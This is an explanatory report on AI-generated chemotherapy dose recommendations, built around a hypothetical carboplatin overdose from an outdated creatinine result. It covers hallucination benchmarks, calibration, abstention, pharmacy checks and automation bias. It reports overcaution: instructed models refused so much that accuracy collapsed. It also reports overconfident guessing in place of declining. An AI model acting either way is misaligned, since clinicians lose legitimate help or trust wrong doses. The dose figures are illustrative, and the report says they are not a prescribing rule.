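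The best figures for the newest models come from a test of general knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the release). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

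A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. A model like Gemini would suit a dosing tool better, if a clinician could answer the questions it left unanswered.

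These rates can change quickly between models. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The rates also provide little evidence about dosing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only 700 of the 6,000 questions in the first version concerned medicine. The test also requires a model to recall facts that an agent in a hospital could look up.

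### Why the scores are too high

Part of the cause is how developers grade their models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, and declining is worth zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that such grading gives models and the companies behind them a reason to attempt every question. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering pays only when:

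probability of being right > k ÷ (1 + k)

The firm's own test sets k at 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is very low for chemotherapy, though it may suit general knowledge questions.

Missing inputs are another cause. On DoseBench questions about missing dosing information, the models averaged 43.4% correct, their lowest score across the six categories. Supplying the package directions raised overall accuracy for all eight models, but six of them then recognised fewer ambiguous cases. The share of ambiguous cases that GPT-5.4-mini recognised fell from 69.0% to 33.3%.

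This result is worrying for oncology agents because many of them retrieve a guideline and then apply it. An agent can put the invented patient's old creatinine result into the Calvert formula and calculate a carboplatin dose of 400 mg without any sign that a current result is missing.

MedGemma's results on the hardest questions suggest that unusual patients can lower accuracy without lowering confidence. Averages then hide the problem. If software gets the dose right for 96% of 950 patients with steady kidney function but for only 40% of 50 patients whose kidneys are failing, it is right for 93.2% overall. If it reported 93% confidence for every patient, it would look almost perfectly calibrated.

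Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. If three agents each get the dose wrong for 15% of patients and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong for about 0.3% of patients. But if outdated clinic letters mislead all three for 10% of patients, they will be wrong together at least that often. Repeating a question to one model has the same weakness. GPT-5.6-terra's five answers to a DoseBench question matched its most common answer 93.6% of the time, although it was right on only 54.8% of questions.

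### The cost of an unchecked error

If software gives each of 1,000 dose recommendations a confidence score of 95%, its users will expect 50 errors. If only 85% are right, there are 150 errors, and a pharmacy that has found 50 may believe it has found them all.

Whether anyone can safely skip a check depends on how much an error costs. Suppose an unchecked error costs 500 times as much as a check, and a check catches every error. Skipping the check then pays only if:

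(1 − share right) × 500 < 1

The share right therefore has to exceed 99.8%. The table gives the costs for 1,000 recommendations, with one check as the unit.

| True share right | Errors | Cost without checks | Cost with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 150 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 50 | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.8% | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |

At this ratio, clinicians should check every dose whether the software is right 85% or 95% of the time. Overconfidence would change that decision only if it raised the confidence score above the threshold. For example, a hospital might stop checking because the software displays 99.9% confidence. If the software is right only 98% of the time, the unchecked errors will cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of the expected 500.

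Overconfidence does more damage when checks are imperfect. If checks catch half of the errors in 1,000 doses, 25 wrong doses get through at a true reliability of 95%, and 75 at 85%. The threshold for skipping checks also falls, to 99.6%, because each check prevents fewer errors. A hospital would do better to improve weak checks than to drop them for this reason.

The ratio of 500 is only illustrative. If a check takes five minutes, 500 checks take about 42 hours of staff time. An overdose that leads to a serious infection could easily cost more than that, but many dosing errors are too small to do harm. To show with 95% confidence that software has passed the threshold of 99.8% correct doses, a hospital would need about 1,500 consecutive recommendations without an error. It would need a separate run for each group it wanted to exempt from checks, including patients whose kidney function is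 changing.

### Overdose, underdose and the aim of treatment

Penalizing every error equally also ignores whether the dose was too high or too low. Janowitz and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the invented patient's risk of each. The table uses a target AUC of 5 and counts an exposure above 6 as an overdose and one below 4 as an underdose. It uses today's creatinine and allows only for uncertainty in her kidney function.

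| Carboplatin dose | Chance of overdose | Chance of underdose |
|---|---|---|
| 270 mg | 4% | 25% |
| 302 mg | 14% | 8% |
| 337 mg | 33% | 2% |
| 400 mg | 73% | less than 0.1% |

If harm is proportional to the dosing error, and each milligram too much does three times the harm of each milligram too little, the best dose is 270 mg, which has a 25% chance of being too high. If underdosing is instead three times as harmful as overdosing, the best dose is 337 mg.

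If surgeons have removed all of a patient's visible disease, her oncologist may accept more toxicity for a better chance of lasting remission. If the cancer has come back several times and the aim is to relieve symptoms, avoiding a week in hospital with an infection may matter more than a slightly better response. The software would need to know the aim of treatment before it could weigh the harm of toxicity against the harm of undertreatment.

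These figures show why separate probabilities of overdose and underdose are more useful than one score. Even a clinician who feared underdosing would have little reason to choose 400 mg. The figures are not a prescribing rule, however. Real harm doesn't rise in a straight line, and measuring her GFR would narrow the range and make the choice less important.

### Training and recalibration

Developers can train a model to give more accurate scores by penalising confident errors. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a reward that depends on the stated confidence c, as a fraction:

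reward = ln(c) if the answer is right, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

If a model is right 85% of the time, its average reward before any rescaling is −0.42 for stating 85% confidence, −0.49 for stating 95%, and −0.70 for stating 99%. Its best policy is therefore to state its true accuracy. The training cut the diagnostic agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.069 to 0.037, while its share of correct hypotheses rose from 75.7% to 81.9%.

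When a hospital had repeated a test during a patient's stay, the agent's training data included only the first result. The agent therefore never had to choose between an old result and a new one, which is the problem that matters most for the invented patient. The simulation also flagged unavailable tests for the agent. A dosing agent would need training on records with conflicting dates and unflagged gaps. It would also need a correct answer for each case, which past orders could not always supply.

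Senoglu and colleagues' method comes closer to teaching a model about missing evidence. They showed each model the questions with the real image and with a black one, and also with altered answer options. The model answered each version ten times, and they used the share of correct answers as the target for its confidence. Its confidence should therefore fall when the image is missing and it can no longer answer reliably. A developer could do the same with dosing by removing the latest creatinine result from some records.

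The training reduced MedGemma's average ECE across three tests from 0.416 to 0.155, but the results on individual tests were mixed. On the easiest set the ECE rose slightly, from 0.146 to 0.184, but when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 93% of the time, up from 63%. On the hardest set the training lowered the confidence scores and the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but the right answer had the higher confidence only 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

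A hospital can also recalibrate scores using its own past cases, and it probably has to, because a model trained to be well calibrated on one kind of question can still be poorly calibrated on others. With ConfTuner, another training method in the same study, MedGemma had an ECE of 0.074 on the kind of questions used in training, but 0.299 and 0.561 on the other two sets.

Local data have limits too. If 190 of 200 recommendations prove right, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 91% and 98%. Few of those 200 patients will have had a sudden change in kidney function, and the hospital would have to repeat the work after a major software update. Recalibration also does not change the doses. Lowering the displayed score from 95% to 85% gives users a more accurate warning, but 150 of the 1,000 doses are still wrong.

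### Abstention, limits and warnings

Abstention means a system declines to recommend a dose, or refers the case to a person, when it is too uncertain. A threshold on the confidence score works only if wrong doses tend to get lower scores than correct ones. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, the most informative scores put 17 of the 19 errors among the 20 lowest-scoring recommendations. With scores like MedGemma's on the hardest questions, referring the 20 lowest-scoring recommendations would catch only about four errors.

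Long tasks make a confidence threshold harder to set. Lin and colleagues tested agents built on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averages over all steps hid overconfidence in the later ones. A threshold that works for patients with short records could therefore fail for someone with years of notes. The tasks were not medical, so a hospital would have to test this on its own records.

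Asking for the information it needs is often better than declining to answer for an agent. The diagnostic agent uses its confidence to decide whether to order another test or give a diagnosis. Similarly, for the invented patient, an agent would search for a newer creatinine result and then recommend repeating the test.

Adding a penalty for expensive tests reduced the average cost per patient from $1,428 to $1,296, but average accuracy across the four diseases also fell, from 82.3% to 81.3%. That may be a fair trade in diagnosis, but it is harder to justify for carboplatin, because a repeat blood test is very cheap compared with a wrong dose.

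Hard dose limits work regardless of the confidence score. A 1,000 mg limit would have stopped the 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol that GPT-4o-mini approved. But the usual carboplatin cap of 750 mg at a target AUC of 5 would not stop the 400 mg order, so a limit for the individual patient would be more useful. The software could recalculate the dose from the newest creatinine result in the laboratory table and hold any order that differs by more than 20%. It would hold the 400 mg order, which is 32% above the recalculated dose.

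Such a rule needs data in fixed fields. Kousar and colleagues also wrote a simple rule-based checker for DoseBench, but it could process only 38 of the 230 questions, mostly because it failed to extract times from ordinary sentences. It got only 13 right. Hospitals already store creatinine results with dates, so a carboplatin rule should be much easier to apply.

If there is no recent result, the software has to warn that an input is missing. Leaving this to the language model can make it too cautious. Kousar and colleagues added an instruction to check the strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. All eight models then approved fewer prohibited doses and recognised more ambiguous cases, but four became less accurate overall. GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses and recognised 95.2% of ambiguous cases, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, and it correctly answered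 only 31 of the 188 questions that had a clear answer.

A fixed rule can also produce too many warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders rely on a seriously outdated creatinine result, and a rule that flags every result more than three days old produces warnings on 300 orders, including all 20. Only one warning in 15 would identify a real problem, and clinicians might start to dismiss the warnings without looking. A warning that appears only when a newer result would change the dose by more than 20% would be right far more often. It would miss patients who have had no newer test, so the software would still need an age limit for them.

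Caution can also delay treatment. Over six three-week cycles, a single one-week delay reduces the amount of drug per week to about 95% of the plan. A one-week delay in every cycle would reduce it to 75%, well below the 85% that Qi and colleagues associated with better survival in breast cancer. For the invented patient, a repeat creatinine test may take only a few hours, a delay worth accepting to avoid a likely overdose. Whether to wait a week for a measured GFR is harder to decide and depends on how quickly her cancer needs treatment.

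## How a chemotherapy order is checked before the drug is given

A dose recommendation becomes an order when a qualified prescriber signs it. Pharmacists and nurses then verify the order, and any of them can stop it. If an AI system recommends 400 mg of carboplatin, an overdose for the hypothetical patient, and her oncologist signs the order, only the pharmacists and nurses can still prevent her from receiving it.

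### From the prescriber to the bedside

In the United States, the main professional standards come from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the Oncology Nursing Society. ASCO's *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024) requires the patient's record to show how the prescriber calculated the dose and which variables they used. The record must also state how often staff re-evaluate those variables and what change prompts a recalculation. For drugs given into a vein or under the skin, four checks follow.

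| Check | Who does it | What they check | Obvious source for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Approved staff, often a pharmacist | Patient, drug, dose, route, rate, cycle, dose calculation and its variables | Regimen and patient's record |
| Preparation | A second licensed clinician | Vials, concentration, volume, diluent | The order |
| Finished product | Two licensed clinicians | Drug, dose, volume, rate, route, expiry, appearance | The order and the label |
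| Bedside | Two licensed clinicians | Patient's identity, drug, dose, rate, route, tubing, pump settings | The patient, the order and the pump |

The last column is an inference, because the standards mostly list the items without giving their source. They do not specify whether the person checking the order should take the creatinine from the order or from the laboratory.

The Scottish Government's *Guidance for the Safe Delivery of Systemic Anti Cancer Therapy* (2025), which hospitals had to implement from July 2026, requires a trained pharmacist or pharmacy technician to verify every prescription for a first cycle and normally every later one. They recalculate body surface area using a recent weight and confirm that laboratory values are within the protocol's limits. They also have to decide whether the dose suits the patient's kidneys and liver, and whether someone has recorded a good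 reason for any dose change. Local policy determines how recent the data must be. In Canada, BC Cancer's *Clinical Cancer Drug Order Review Checklist* (2024) lists similar checks, including drug interactions, the interval since the last treatment and, where relevant, pregnancy.

Nurses mostly compare the drug with the prescription. In Scotland they also look for the signature showing that pharmacy has verified it, and they assess the patient on the day of treatment. If the patient's condition has changed significantly since the last review, they must tell the prescriber.

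The evidence for these checks is limited. Siegel, LeFebvre and colleagues (2024), who wrote the full text of the American standards, searched 5,248 publications and found few that were relevant enough, so the panel relied mainly on informal consensus and expert opinion. It added the bedside check in 2024 because pharmacies now often prepare drugs far from the patient, sometimes for use at home.

The panel also decided that two people should verify height and weight before a new treatment plan, partly because a study of 10,000 medical records had found errors such as mistyped weights in 20% of them. No such rule covers creatinine, although it matters at least as much as height and weight for carboplatin dosing.

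### How many errors the checks catch

*Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, a 2011 French study, followed one hospital's prescriptions for a year. Staff found 449 errors in 341 of 6,607 prescriptions (5.2%). They intercepted all but 13 before the drug was given, so about one error reached a patient for every 500 prescriptions. A senior oncologist had already approved the prescriptions containing 19% of the errors.

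The French hospital's 97% interception rate includes only errors that somebody noticed. If the oncologist, the pharmacist and the nurses all accept an outdated creatinine result, the patient gets too much carboplatin and the error is not counted. Fifty such errors would have reduced the true rate to 87%.

American figures vary more. PSNet's *Right Regimen, Wrong Cancer* describes a study that found an error rate of 3%. Pharmacists and nurses intercepted about half of the errors, and no patient was injured. A later study of nearly 1,400 visits to four cancer centres or clinics found between 0.3 and 5.8 errors per 100 visits, depending on the site. A frequent problem was two sets of active orders for the same patient.

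These rates vary partly because studies count different kinds of errors. In *Evaluation of clinical interventions made by pharmacists in chemotherapy preparation*, pharmacists intervened in 22% of cases when they screened prescriptions and in 4% when they released the drug. Two earlier studies found errors in 17.1% and 12% of orders, but at least half of those errors were kinds the newer study did not count, such as a missing consent form.

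Electronic ordering prevents many errors before anyone checks for them. *Computer programs used in the field of hospital pharmacy* reports that errors fell from 15% of 940 prescribed regimens to 5% of 1,505 after a Swiss hospital introduced electronic ordering. Of the 75 remaining errors, 69 were in orders that did not use one of the system's templates. The study compared the periods before and after the system was introduced, so other changes at the hospital may also have reduced errors.

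Human checkers raise false alarms too. According to *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*, only 14.9% of pharmacists' interventions on chemotherapy led to a correction, compared with 30–40% or more in earlier studies. Many interventions concerned laboratory results slightly outside the limits. Some of these were useful even though the order stayed the same, because they confirmed that the doctor had seen the result.

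### The 1994 overdose at Dana-Farber

In November 1994 Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at *The Boston Globe*, entered the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute for experimental breast cancer treatment. Doctors there were testing high doses of cyclophosphamide, a cell-killing drug, with stem cell transplants. A research fellow apparently misread the trial protocol, according to court documents described in Medical Economics' *Who caused tragic medication mistake*. Lehman and another woman each received the full four-day dose on each of the four days (Leskovsek, 1999, *Chemotherapy Review*).

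Lehman died of complications of the overdose on 3 December 1994, aged 39, as Conway and Weingart (2005), two of the institute's leaders, recall in *Organizational Change in the Face of Highly Public Errors*. The other woman survived with heart damage.

The hospital's rules required two pharmacists to verify each order, and the first was supposed to do the calculations himself, according to TIME's *The Disturbing Case of the Cure That Killed the Patient*. Yet nurses, physicians and pharmacists missed the overdose on each of the four days (Glenn, in *Learning From Disaster*). The Roanoke Times reported that a dozen or more staff overlooked it.

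A recalculation can easily miss this kind of error. Suppose a protocol specifies 4,000 mg/m² over four days, or 1,000 mg/m² a day. If the order gives 4,000 mg/m² as the daily dose, a pharmacist who multiplies that figure by the patient's body surface area will get the same number of milligrams as the order. To find the error, the pharmacist has to check the daily dose in the protocol.

The patient's reaction should have been another warning. TIME reports that doctors called it the worst they had ever seen but considered it normal for such an aggressive treatment. The reaction was harder to judge because the regimen was experimental and staff had little experience of how patients normally reacted to it.

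Afterwards the hospital changed its pharmacy software to block doses above preset limits and, according to CancerNetwork's *Dana-Farber Institutes New Drug Ordering Rules*, introduced a separate review of all high-dose orders. Dose limits are a good defence against a fourfold overdose, but not against an ordinary-looking dose such as the invented patient's 400 mg.

### Which checks catch the old creatinine

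The order for the invented patient might read "carboplatin 400 mg, target AUC 5, creatinine 0.9 mg/dL". If the laboratory reported a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL that morning, the dose should be no more than 302 mg.

| Check | What the checker finds | Stops the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist recalculates from the creatinine on the order | 5 × (55 + 25) = 400 mg | No |
| Software compares the dose with the 750 mg cap | 400 mg is below the cap | No |
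| Pharmacist looks up the latest creatinine | 5 × (35.4 + 25) = 302 mg | Yes |
| Second clinician checks the preparation | 40 mL at 10 mg/mL contains 400 mg | No |
| Two clinicians compare the bag with the order | Both state 400 mg | No |
| Two nurses check identity, dose and pump at the bedside | Everything matches the order | No |
| Nurse asks how the patient has been | She has been vomiting and passing little urine | Perhaps |

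The American standards require at least six checks: one of the order, one of the preparation, two of the finished product and two at the bedside. Only the check of the order covers the variables in the calculation, so the other five can all be done perfectly and the patient will still receive 400 mg. Those five are still needed because they catch the wrong drug, the wrong patient and the wrong pump setting, which a new creatinine result would not reveal.

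A pharmacist who verifies the order the day before treatment will find 0.9 in the laboratory table and correctly approve 400 mg. This morning's result makes that approval out of date, but the nurses will still see the signature on the order. Software therefore has to reopen the verification when a relevant result changes. Hospitals can set a rule for this, such as a 20% change in estimated kidney function, under the requirement to record what change prompts a recalculation.

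The nurse's conversation with the patient is a weaker check, but it uses a separate source of information. For example, vomiting can cause dehydration, which can raise creatinine. If no one has repeated the blood test, the patient's report of vomiting might be the only sign that the old result no longer applies.

### What makes a check independent

Siegel and colleagues define independent verification as a check by someone the first person has not influenced. They argue that the checker must work at a different time and place from the first person and must not rely on that person's word. But two pharmacists in separate rooms can still use the same outdated creatinine result, so for a dose calculation the checker also needs to obtain the inputs separately.

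A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share s of dosing errors comes from wrong inputs, and checkers who take the inputs from the order always miss these. Each checker independently misses a share m of the other errors. With n checkers, the share of errors that everyone misses is:

share missed = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

The table uses invented figures of 20% for s and 10% for m. It also assumes that a pharmacist who looks up the inputs misses 10% of errors of either kind.

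| Checkers | Errors that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| One, using the inputs on the order | 28% |
| Two, both using the inputs on the order | 20.8% |
| Four, all using the inputs on the order | 20.0% |
| Two, one using the order and one looking up the inputs | 2.8% |

If all the checkers copy the inputs, adding more of them cannot reduce the share below 20%. One checker who opens the laboratory table reduces it more than any number of checkers who do not.

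An AI system's display can make that lookup quick or nearly impossible. If it shows only "Carboplatin 302 mg, confidence 94%", a pharmacist has nothing to check. For the invented patient, a useful display would include the following.

| Item | What the pharmacist should see |
|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.4 mg/dL today, 0.9 mg/dL three weeks ago, with a link to the laboratory table |
| Body measurements | 165 cm and 60 kg, with the date of each measurement |
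| Formulas | Cockcroft-Gault, 35.4 mL/min; Calvert, target AUC 5 |
| Guideline | The hospital's protocol and the kidney-dosing guideline, with version dates |
| Change from last cycle | None, because this is her first cycle |
| Open question | Creatinine may still be rising, so repeat the test |

Even if the system had found only the old result, its date would prompt many pharmacists to look for a newer one.

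The change from the last cycle matters later in treatment. If low platelets after her first cycle lead the oncologist to cut the carboplatin dose to 75%, she should receive about 227 mg. An agent that recalculates from creatinine alone would propose 302 mg again, and its arithmetic would look correct. In the Irish study *An audit of the implementation of an oral anti cancer medicines*, the most common obstacle to verification was that pharmacists did not know why a dose had been reduced. Ireland's national prescribing system does show pharmacists the history of each drug order, including who changed the dose (National Cancer Control Programme, *NCIS Guide Pharmacist Verification*, 2025).

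Clinicians in a hospital also need to use the same formulas. In Australia, the Clinical Excellence Commission's *High-Risk Medicine Standard* (2024) tells hospitals in New South Wales to have all their clinicians use the same methods for BSA and kidney function. Otherwise, a pharmacist who gets 307 mg with one equation may spend time querying a correct 302 mg from another. However, everyone then shares the chosen formula's errors, so for a patient with unusual muscle mass, a measured glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is a more independent check than a second calculation.

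If the software displays the AI's full calculation, the pharmacist may read it instead of doing their own. Software could hide the AI's dose until the pharmacist has entered one. This would take longer, but a disagreement between the two doses could then reveal an error. For a standard formula, the pharmacist's time is probably better spent checking the inputs, since a simple calculator can repeat the arithmetic.

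### A proposal to keep dosing decisions with physicians

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (June 2026) sort clinical tasks by how much of the work a hospital may hand to AI. They classify drafting a clinical note as a low-risk task that AI may assist with. AI may also suggest diagnoses or flag a dose that looks wrong for the patient's kidney function, as long as a clinician reviews its output before acting. It may carry out some routine steps, such as scheduling follow-up, within fixed rules.

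Pan and colleagues place chemotherapy dosing in their most restricted group, "nondelegable". AI may provide information or options, but a physician must make and explicitly confirm the decision, and software may not carry it out alone. High-stakes or disputed cases need a second review. For chemotherapy dose adjustments, the physician would also consult colleagues such as pharmacists and nurses.

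This classification does not ban AI dose recommendations. A system could apparently still offer 302 mg as an option for the oncologist. It could also warn that 400 mg looks too high, the kind of kidney-dosing alert that Pan and colleagues allow under supervision.

Four triggers determine how closely a clinician must check a recommendation. Pan and colleagues give the example of an oncology patient who, like the invented patient, has declining kidney function. Her case would set off at least three of the triggers.

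| Trigger | The invented patient |
|---|---|
| Severity of harm if the recommendation is wrong | An overdose could cause a fatal infection or bleeding |
| Irreversibility and urgency | Nobody can take back an infusion, though there is time to repeat a blood test |
| Uncertainty or conflict | Two creatinine results give very different doses |
| Risk of bias against some groups of patients | Depends on how well the hospital has tested the system on older women |

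The conflict trigger works only if a person or software has found both creatinine results. An agent that finds only the old one will report no conflict. The severity trigger would still require a careful review of any chemotherapy dose, but a physician could base that review on the same old result and sign for 400 mg. To be reliable, the conflict trigger would have to search the laboratory table directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

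Pan and colleagues propose an untested framework. They developed it from existing literature, without collecting data or running a formal expert consensus process, and they acknowledge that no prospective evidence yet shows how it affects patients or workload. They warn that extra confirmations could delay care and cause alert fatigue, where clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them. They suggest trying the framework in small pilots and monitoring how often clinicians override or bypass the checks.

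### AI as the checker

Language models can also check other people's work for errors. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study by Peter May and colleagues, who planted errors in invented cancer records. In complex discharge summaries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%. Oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found 35.6%.

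The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that did not fit the rest of the record. A model does not tire as it reads, so it should be good at finding such errors, and the gap between Gemini and the specialists is too large to dismiss. But a model can find a contradiction only if the text contains both sides of it. A summary of the invented patient's record that included only the creatinine of 0.9 and the dose of 400 mg would contain no contradiction.

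Language models do less well at judging prescriptions. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, with 270 known problems. The best model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, found 70.4% of the problems, and the weakest, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, found 45.2%. Oncology was among the hardest specialties, with an average of 47.1%. The models scored similarly when retested a day later, so asking the same model twice would probably not find most of the problems it had missed.

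A hospital would more likely give such a model to a pharmacist than rely on the model alone. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six pharmacists and 91 planted errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. The pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. With so few pharmacists, the differences between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists and the model together found 66%, and the model alone found 52%.

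Wrong dosing was the only category in which the model made the pharmacists less accurate, lowering their accuracy from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's wrong answers may have misled them. This category matters most for chemotherapy, but few of the invented patients had cancer and the study was not designed to test chemotherapy doses. A newer model with access to the hospital's own protocols might do better.

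High detection rates also show little about how often a model raises false alarms. In Huang and colleagues' study, the main score did not penalise a model for reporting nonexistent problems, so a model that flagged everything could have scored well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chemotherapy orders contain an error and a model finds 49 of them. If it also flags 5% of the correct orders, about half of its warnings will be real, but if it flags 20% of them, only about one in five will be.

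When errors are rare, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searched medical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. It found about 95% of the real cases and correctly dismissed about 94% of the others, yet only about 15% of its warnings were right. These figures imply that roughly 1% of the encounters involved a real case, so in 1,000 encounters the system would find about 10 real cases and raise about 59 false alarms. Zitu and colleagues therefore recommend using such systems to select cases for a pharmacist to review. None of the 19 studies they reviewed directly tested whether a model chose correctly between holding, reducing and delaying treatment.

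An AI checker can share the errors of the AI it checks, for example if both read the same outdated clinic letters. Using a model from another company may help with mistakes in reasoning, but it does not supply a missing blood result. A better checker would ignore the first AI's summary and get the creatinine result directly from the laboratory table.

Ordinary software can do that too. A language model is more useful for information that has no fixed field in the record. If a nurse writes after a phone call that the patient has been vomiting for three days, a dosing rule will not take the note into account, but a language model could show it to the pharmacist next to the creatinine result.

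## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

The newest creatinine result is usually in the laboratory table, but a pharmacist may be less likely to look there when a recommendation is already on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

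Today's creatinine result supports a carboplatin dose of at most 302 mg for the hypothetical 70-year-old woman, but either kind of error could result in her getting 400 mg. The pharmacist makes an error of commission by approving an AI system's recommendation of 400 mg based on her outdated creatinine result. It is an error of omission if her oncologist orders 400 mg without AI and the pharmacist approves it because the checking software showed no warning.

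### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

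The gap of 11.6 points understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below its starting level.

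Errors of omission can be just as common. In a 2017 Australian experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated ordering system, with one prescribing error in each case. They missed the error in 49% of cases when they had no software to check their orders, in 8% when the software warned them, and in 78% when it failed to warn them. The researchers had told them that the warnings were sometimes wrong and that they should check a drug reference. Experienced pharmacists would presumably miss fewer errors, but they could still assume that an order is safe because the software gave no warning.

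Doctors can be good at rejecting a dose that looks wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then showed them an AI recommendation. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion.

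But the unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have noticed that the number was implausible. Noticing implausible numbers would not help them catch an error in an ordinary-looking dose, such as the invented patient's 400 mg.

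Evidence from cancer treatment is thin, and no one appears to have tested how many reviewers approve wrong chemotherapy doses planted in AI recommendations. In the closest study of dosing, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians chose a radiation dose for past patients before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They changed 57% of their decisions in lung cancer and 47% in liver cancer, mostly towards the AI's dose. On average, they also agreed more with one another afterwards. The AI may have helped, but clinicians would also agree more if they all moved towards a wrong dose.

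In the bladder cancer study *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms that draw the outlines used to aim radiation. The worse algorithm still led to the worse result after physicians reviewed and adjusted the outlines.

In *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026) found two studies that compared language models with tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan treatment, for gynaecological cancers like the invented patient's. In the larger study, with 599 patients, ChatGPT 5.0's recommendation on chemotherapy differed from the board's in 8.2% of cases. Both studies measured agreement between the model and the specialists, so they don't show what a doctor would do after seeing a wrong recommendation.

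Doctors may also defer to AI less in everyday care than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who had not. This is evidence that they did not simply copy the assessment, but the analysis did not test how physicians respond to wrong advice.

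### Why people defer

One mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the first number they see and adjust it too little. Festor and colleagues measure the pull of a recommendation with a simple ratio:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

If a pharmacist calculates 302 mg for the invented patient, sees the AI's 400 mg and settles on 351 mg, the influence is 0.5, because the pharmacist moved halfway to the AI's dose. The 351 mg dose is a 16% overdose, even though compromising feels safe.

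AI suggestions also influence doctors who have not calculated a dose of their own. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors chose without it. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted it by 70 mL an hour, but that change could have been due to chance.

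Experience offers some protection against accepting wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Rating a mammogram requires more judgement than calculating a carboplatin dose, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a pharmacist who has the right inputs.

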